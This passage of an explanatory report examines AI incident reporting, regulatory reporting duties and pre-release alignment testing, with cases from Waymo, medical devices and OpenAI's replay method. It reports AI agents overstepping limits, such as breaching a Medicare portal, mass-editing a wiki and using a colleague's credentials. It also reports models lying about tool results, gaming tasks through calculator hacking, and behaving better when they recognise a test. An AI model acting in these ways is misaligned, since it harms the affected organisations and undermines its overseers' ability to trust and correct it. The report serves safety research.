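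The five violations are weaker evidence than they look, because NewsNation dates the latest of the 19 to 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the fix. The later violations are better evidence. By mid-January the district had counted 24, including another five in the roughly five and a half school weeks after 17 November. At the autumn average of 1.5 a week, we would expect about eight in that period, and would see five or fewer by chance about one time in five. So the fix had not stopped the violations, but these numbers are too small to show whether it had made them rarer.

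In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, including one in January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and then asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the same bus. A parking-lot test of the car alone would not have exposed the cause of this violation, because the car relied on the assistant's answer.

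On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) could not check that claim, and notes that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed.

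Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the period after it was also longer. Waymo finished installing the fix about 13 weeks into the school year, and about 35 more school weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate, 57% of the incidents would have come afterwards. NHTSA also began looking only in October 2025, so it may have missed some early cases.

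Waymo's claim makes the trend in incidents harder to judge. If the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, most of them must have happened in about 15 school weeks after the fix, and the weekly rate could hardly have fallen before March. If they continued without citations, the claim is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

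### What the bus cameras could count

Austin's cameras cover every bus on every school day, so the count does not depend on whether anyone noticed or reported a violation. The number of buses and school days also stays roughly constant, so a rise in the weekly count probably means that more cars are passing illegally.

The district could also separate Waymo's cars from everyone else's. A national total would have hidden the pattern, because 1.5 violations a week in Austin is only one for every 1.3 million miles driven by the whole fleet. If Waymo had tried the August release on 5% of its cars for four weeks, those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles and, at that rate, probably had no violations.

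The district did not know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus and waited as they should, so it could not compare their violation rate with that of other drivers. It had mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August, and Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of that total. Waymo's cars broke the law less often than other drivers if they made up 1% of the encounters with stopped buses, but almost three times as often if they made up 0.1%. Waymo reviewed the rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but its recall report gives no figures.

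Even a favourable comparison would not have satisfied the district's police. The assistant chief told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept reoffending. A ticket changes one person's behaviour, but a robotaxi's behaviour changes only when engineers change the software, and that changes every car in the fleet at once.

### Medical devices and the MAUDE database

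Most incident databases depend on reports that people submit voluntarily or because the law requires it, rather than on cameras. One of the largest is MAUDE, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices. Manufacturers must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection.

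Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices to the 943 reports about them between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. Its own table gives 82% for the four largest product codes, so that figure looks too high.)

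This doesn't mean that the two products are unusually dangerous, since their makers may report problems more diligently or the products may be used more. Many complaints about the glucose meter turned out to concern user error, such as using an expired test strip. In both reports filed as deaths, the family said either that the device was not to blame or that nothing suggested it was. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both concerned a reported failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

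None of the 943 reports includes the location of the event, and 32% have no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Austin's case depended on knowing where and when each violation happened. If a device began to fail at one hospital in one season, nobody could find the pattern in these records.

Even if the forms were filled in better, they would still miss gradual shift, because each form describes one event and one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, since it also implied a 20% chance of health. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it. This fault can be seen only across a group of patients, and the database has no form for groups. Michigan's sepsis alerts in 2020 were a similar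 case, because the problem was the number of alerts.

Doctors may also stop using a device that no longer helps. They have no reason to call this a malfunction, so the clearest sign that a device has become outdated goes unreported.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report any substantial change in a device's training data or conditions of use to the FDA every three months. These reports would cover changes the manufacturer knows about. As they acknowledge, the reports would be less useful for detecting a change in one hospital's patients, which the manufacturer may never hear about.

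In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared reports with recalls for 903 devices followed until August 2024. They searched both MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries. Of the 77 devices that appeared in either source, 21 (27%) had been recalled, compared with 22 (2.7%) of the 826 that appeared in neither. A report is therefore a useful warning, but just over half of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either source. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names, and some of the reports it found may have come after the recall.

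### Why counts mislead without a denominator

The number of reports about a system depends on how much people use it, how often it causes harm, and how often someone reports the harm:

R = N × h × q

Here N is the number of uses, h is the number of harms per use, and q is the share of harms that lead to a report. A regulator usually sees only R, the number of reports, but wants to know h. Suppose an AI tool starts with a million uses a year, one harm per 10,000 uses, and one report per ten harms.

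| What changes | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Share reported | Actual harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| The tool becomes twice as harmful, and half the users leave | 500,000 | 2 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| The tool becomes twice as harmful, and people tire of reporting | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
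| A news story prompts more people to report | 1,000,000 | 1 | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The count doubles when the tool is as safe as before, and does not change in both cases where the tool has become twice as harmful. The news story causes the largest rise, even though it did not change the tool.

Dividing reports by N, the number of uses, would correct the second and third rows but not the fourth, where the rate of reports per use is the same as in the starting year. Estimating q requires a second record of harms that does not rely on the same reporters. If an audit of hospital files finds 50 harms and only six of them are also in the database, then q is about 12%, and a database with 30 reports implies about 250 harms. This is the same calculation as with seeded errors, but it uses the audit's findings instead of planted mistakes. It assumes that the harms in the audit were as likely to be reported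 as any others, which is false if the auditors and the reporters both notice mainly the dramatic cases.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some AI companies to report serious incidents. Both follow the basic design of MAUDE, with a list of harms and a deadline for reporting them.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 72 requires the same providers to monitor their systems after release. The EU postponed the start of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until those dates, Articles 72 and 73 have little practical effect.

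Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those that the EU considers a "systemic risk". It requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines that Fortune (2026) gives for Article 55, 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

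| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same kinds of serious incident | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk |
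| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives it | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| In force | From December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 |

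California's threshold is much higher than the EU's. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A faulty hiring system that rejected thousands of qualified women could be a serious incident in the EU, but it would fall far below California's threshold. The standard deadline in both places is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, so a company that looks less hard for incidents has more time to report them.

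A slow change would rarely trigger any of these duties. Suppose a hospital model misses 30% of 1,000 sepsis cases in one year and 40% of 1,000 in the next. At the earlier rate, about 100 of the 400 patients missed in the second year would have had an alert, but nobody can tell which 100. Article 73 covers harm that a system causes indirectly, so if one of those patients died, the death could in principle be reportable. But the provider would need some reason to link that particular death to the model, and only the yearly totals show the decline.

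The online shop would not have to report anything either. Its refund chatbot is not a high-risk system, the shop does not develop frontier models, and losing four reviewers is not a harm. A duty to report could arise only if something went wrong later.

Article 72 comes closest to covering gradual change. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to check that the system still meets the law's requirements. A provider could do this with the drift detectors and canary tests that hospitals and model providers already use. However, the article doesn't specify how large a change must be before a provider has to report it, and it doesn't require providers to publish what they find.

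### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly broke into or misused other organisations' systems, and outsiders often learned of it months later. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

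Another case became public only because outsiders documented it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming forum, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks when Reuters broke the story in early September. It said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared, and that it was past time to define standards for such disclosures. Within days, outside researchers had found at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

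OpenAI's reason makes some sense for a company deciding what is newsworthy, but it is backwards for anyone tracking a trend, because a tenth similar incident shows that the problem is continuing.

No US law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents, according to Fortune. That fits SB 53's high threshold, since nobody appears to have been hurt. The law's clause on models that deceive their developers might apply to agents that evade restrictions, but only if their behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI would make that judgement first. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline.

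By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Recent months look safer when reports arrive late, so the smaller number of cases after June may not mean that its agents behaved better. Suppose 12 incidents happen every month, and three of them become public in each of the following four months. At the end of October, the public would know of 12 incidents from June, nine from July, six from August, three from September and none from October, even though the rate had stayed the same.

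Sorting incidents by report date creates the opposite illusion. The entry for the wiki takeover in the OECD's public incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), is dated September, almost four months after the edits began. A chart of such entries would show a surge in the autumn, when journalists were paying attention.

Companies that disclose more incidents look worse in incident collections. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, because they depend on what each company discloses, and a developer that published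 nothing would have no incidents in the collection.

These cases support the complaint at NIST's workshops about relying on news coverage. NHTSA's form for the Waymo investigation lists "Media Reports" as what prompted it. Bystanders can film a driverless car on a public road, but a chatbot that has become slightly worse at advising lonely people has no such witnesses. Rao and colleagues also quote a workshop participant who was unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Even when complaints reach the developer, as they did when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, staff may not connect them with a cause.

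### Near misses and trends

All of Austin's school bus incidents were near misses in which no car hit a child, so a system that recorded only injuries would have included none of them. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but illegally passing a bus without hitting anything is not a crash.

Near misses are also useful because they are common, and a change in a common event shows up sooner. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 50 near misses a month, one near miss in 100 ends in an injury, and the near misses then rise to 75 a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level, an analyst needs about

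7.85 × (50 + 75) / (75 − 50)² = 1.6

months of data from before the change and the same from after it. An analyst who counted only injuries would be looking for a rise from 0.5 a month to 0.75, and would need 157 months on each side, or 13 years.

Using near misses to judge the risk of injury works only if both have the same causes. A company could eliminate many minor violations with one fix and leave a rare, deadly fault untouched. A rise in reported near misses may also mean that staff have become more willing to report them, which is usually good. People will not report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. To address this in aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days.

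Article 88 of the EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents, even when no single incident is serious. Manufacturers measure the rise against a frequency they stated in advance, so they have to estimate how much their devices are used. A similar rule for AI systems could have covered Waymo's increase in illegal passes in October 2025 before anyone was hurt. But it would also give companies a reason to set the expected frequency too high, so a regulator would have to check that figure first.

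*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. These records would help explain a single failure such as the Medicare breach. To detect a trend, a company must also keep at least a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, broken down by week, place and type of use.

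## What alignment tests hold fixed, and a method that replays real traffic

Incident reports are written after harm has occurred, so developers also test a model before they release it. Alignment evaluations test whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend, not how capable it is. Most score the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, so, like canary evaluations, they can miss changes in the users, the tools and the people who check the output.

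### Two deployments of one model

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the problem with two medical systems built on the same model. The first passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second requires the model to collect the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers from the question alone, while the second identifies the missing information and makes no recommendation until someone supplies it.

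In the notation B = f(M, S, C), the two systems share M and differ in S. A test of M alone gives both the same score, so a hospital can't use the score to choose between them. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it fit the same data equally well, as B is here. The test also leaves out C, so the score could not have reflected the shop's new customers or its missing reviewers. Anyone who infers deployed behaviour from the score has to assume that S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

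### What 16 benchmarks score

Benchmarks could narrow this gap by testing how a model works with a user. To see whether 16 benchmarks do this, Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders read their documentation and score each from 0 to 2 on eight properties, such as whether it rewards a model for clarifying a vague request. None of the 16 measures whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that serve customers under a company's rules, scored above 0 for letting users steer how the model reaches its answer, and it scored 1 out of 2.

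The two coders initially disagreed about one zero in the row. One gave HELM, a large collection of tests, a 1 for its measures of explanation, but they settled on 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than users. Using real conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million chat logs, but it scores a single reply against a checklist.

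The 16 benchmarks are a selection, and some of the eight properties come from the researchers' own earlier work. The audit also can't show how much harm goes unnoticed because of the gaps. Still, the shop depends on the missing property. If the chatbot quotes the order date and the returns policy, a reviewer can confirm a refund in seconds, and quick checks matter more when fewer reviewers remain.

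### One instruction, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues then measured that property in three models. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, for 180 transcripts in total. Twelve of the 15 questions left out important information. Two coders who could not see the system prompts scored how well each answer helped the user check it. The table gives the average scores, out of 2, for the 12 incomplete questions.

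| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum but did not improve GPT-4o's. Llama's score was highest when it ran as a plain chatbot, though chance could explain the differences between its scores. A prompt that works with one model may therefore be useless with another, so operators should retest their prompts when their provider replaces the model.

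Each average comes from only 12 answers. The GPT-4o result is also puzzling, because the paper includes an example conversation, separate from the experiment, in which GPT-4o responds to this kind of prompt by stating its confidence, listing its assumptions and suggesting ways to verify them. No real users took part, so the experiment changed M and S but not C. The sepsis alerts of 2020 are better evidence that C matters.

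### What model tests can still establish

A model test's result still holds after deployment if the scaffolding and context stay the same, and it remains useful if they change in ways that can have only a limited effect. Suppose the shop's chatbot gets 4% of refund decisions wrong in testing, and no likely change in its customers would move that figure by more than two percentage points. The live error rate would then be between 2% and 6%, which is low enough for a shop that can tolerate 10% but not for one that needs less than 5%.

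Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that model tests are useful for what they measure. But they treat evidence from a simpler setting as an upper bound on how well a deployed system would do, and their own results count against this. Claude did far better with the right instructions than as a plain chatbot, so a deployed system can do better or worse than the bare model.

How much difference the context makes is a matter for measurement, and a company with millions of users has the data to measure it.

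### How OpenAI replays conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tests a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
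2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** The researchers run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast.** They fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model grades the replies. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
5. **Measure again.** After release, they apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

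The questions come from real users rather than from benchmark designers, so each topic appears about as often as people raise it. Before switching models, the shop could likewise have the new one answer last month's messages instead of the questions from January.

OpenAI sampled only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details before using the conversations. The sample excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business customers and from programs that call the models directly.

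### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive "Thinking" models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned.

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a set of challenging prompts for this, taken from real use, that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%).

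That is a small sample, and the whole difference comes from two of the nine categories compared. On extremism, the challenging prompts produced no failures from any model, so they missed three real changes. On violent wrongdoing, they predicted the wrong direction of change twice. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate hardly moved, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

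The simulation did less well against the simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows six categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
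| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. In its figures for GPT-5.4, using the old rates as forecasts also gave a median error of about 1.5-fold, and a worst error of about fivefold. For calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, the real rate was 21 times the forecast and about three times the old rate.

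The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, though, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those that do. The simulation would have given OpenAI useful warning that lying about tools would triple, but it would also have led OpenAI to expect made-up facts to halve, when they increased by a fifth.

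OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. According to the paper, the researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After looking, they corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. These corrections turned the method's slight average advantage over the old rates into a slight disadvantage.

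The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one clear success, in hindsight. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. OpenAI has since used the method on later models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the misbehaviours in that model's system card came from deployment simulation.

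### Changed conversations and imperfect reproduction

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed, or because the simulation reproduces ChatGPT imperfectly. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own conversations again in the simulator. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate of a misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) its real rate after release. Then

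r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right compares two sets of conversations in the same simulator, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares the simulator with the live service on conversations from the same deployment, so it measures how imperfectly the simulator reproduces the service. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the new conversations gives 8, and the real rate is 32. The change in conversations made the forecast 1.25 times too high, and the simulator made it four times too low. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 3.2 times too low.

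Imperfect reproduction accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, changes in what people wrote altered the rate of each tracked misbehaviour by a factor of at most about 2.5. A rough limit like this makes a model test useful. But the two sets of conversations came from the same product less than four months apart, and an average over all users can hide a larger change in a small group.

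Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in service. In the median category, this variation was larger than the difference between successive models. In the categories that varied most, the difference between models was larger.

OpenAI was also updating the system prompt and other settings during those weeks, so S changed along with C, and we can't conclude from the variation that users usually matter more than the model. Chance probably added to the variation too. If the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled from GPT-5 fell evenly across its 14 weeks, a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would have appeared only once or twice a week, and its weekly rate could easily have doubled or dropped to zero by chance. Williams and colleagues say forecasts may improve if they use only the most recent conversations.

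An operator could also use replay after release to look for the cause of a change. If the live rate of misbehaviour rises but the current model does no worse than before on a replay of last month's conversations, the model has probably not changed, and the operator should look at the new conversations and the live tools.

### Tests that models recognise

Real conversations also help with evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves with users. Suppose a model misleads users in 5% of the conversations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognised 99% of test questions as tests, the measured rate would be about 1%, while the live rate would be close to 5%.

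Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify each as a test or as real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the misclassified transcripts from real use came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations. This is close to the rate for real use, as expected, because the simulation replaces only the last reply.

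Even if a model can recognize a test when asked, its reasoning may not include that possibility unprompted. Mentions of an alignment evaluation appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% of transcripts in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in real use. These rates are much lower than the detector's, but the gap between tests and real use is still large.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make artificial tests as realistic as real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised the tasks in logs of the institute's own work with Claude Code. One model then recreated each task for the model under test by playing the user and inventing the tools' output. When models had to identify which of two transcripts came from a test, the best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than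 guessing.

The models could still recognize the institute's tests for sabotage of AI safety research, because those tasks were more sensitive than everyday work. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, and a more convincing simulator cannot remove it. Replay avoids the problem by using only tasks that people set in real use, but few of those tasks offer a chance for sabotage. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but it acknowledges that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident that nobody would catch it.

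Newer models can usually tell simulated tests from real transcripts. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had models compare the two and choose the more realistic one. Models would choose a perfect simulation in 50% of pairs. After the researchers used extra computation to refine each step of the simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the test in 7% of pairs, up from 2%, and GPT-5.5 in 6%, up from 1%.

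Making the tests' surroundings more realistic changed which faults they found, as well as how many. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, because the realistic scenarios no longer provoked them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests buried in routine work.

Bad behaviour in an obvious test is still informative. After models took unsanctioned actions during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the institute investigated one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Its report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), notes that some models describe even real use as a simulation. It therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

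### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024 that LENS was based on. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private traffic. Predictions from the WildChat replays about which of two models would misbehave more were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

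The comparison roughly tests how quickly forecasts lose accuracy as the conversations behind them get older. Using conversations that were two to three years old and from different people increased the average error by only about 40%. However, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that individual errors varied widely, with 95% of WildChat forecasts falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

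The forecasts were worst for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in those six categories as in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, unless a few extreme errors account for most of the larger figure. But it is plausible that the forecasts were worse for agent misbehaviour, because WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

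They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Anthropic researchers had already ranked 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. One explanation is that ordinary chats reveal how a model would act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may instead measure common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. The replies, including those from OpenAI's competitors, were judged by an OpenAI model.

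### Changes that replay misses

Replay uses conversations with people who already use the product. Suppose it predicts 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the new model then attracts new users who make up 10% of traffic and whose rate is 200 per 100,000. The overall rate will be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29, almost three times the forecast. Existing users' behaviour also changes, partly in response to the new model, but the replayed conversations contain only their responses to the old one.

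The method also stops after one new reply. In OpenAI's early experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But some harms build up over many exchanges, and encouragement of emotional reliance had the third-largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4, although Williams and colleagues do not attribute that error to stopping after one reply.

Conversations with an old model rarely include requests that only a more powerful one could handle. If the new model can work alone for a day or use a new tool, people will give it jobs that do not appear in last month's traffic. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such large changes in capability.

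Even familiar tools are hard to replay. An unreleased model with access to live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so for coding agents the researchers had another model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff and gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to online services. A judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of these.

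A simulated tool built from past records behaves as the real tool used to, so a replay run in May could not have reflected the June update to the shop's refund tool.

Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. ChatGPT's volume in July 2025 was 18 billion messages a week, so a failure in one message in ten million would happen 1,800 times a week.

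One remedy is to create the rare situation within a real session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut public coding sessions partway through and had another model continue them towards a temptation. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's credentials are in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used those credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. A judge picked these continuations as real about as often as the original sessions (42% and 43% of the time), though that comparison used only ten source sessions. The judge picked scenarios that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time.

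The overall rate of such a failure is

P(failure) = P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

Lim and Neo measure the second factor. To estimate the first, an operator would have to count how often agents actually find a colleague's credentials. That frequency can change after release, like anything else in the deployment context.

Replay also ends before anyone acts on the reply. Even a perfect replay would have given the shop the same forecast in January and December, though the shop's remaining reviewers were correcting far fewer of the chatbot's errors by then.
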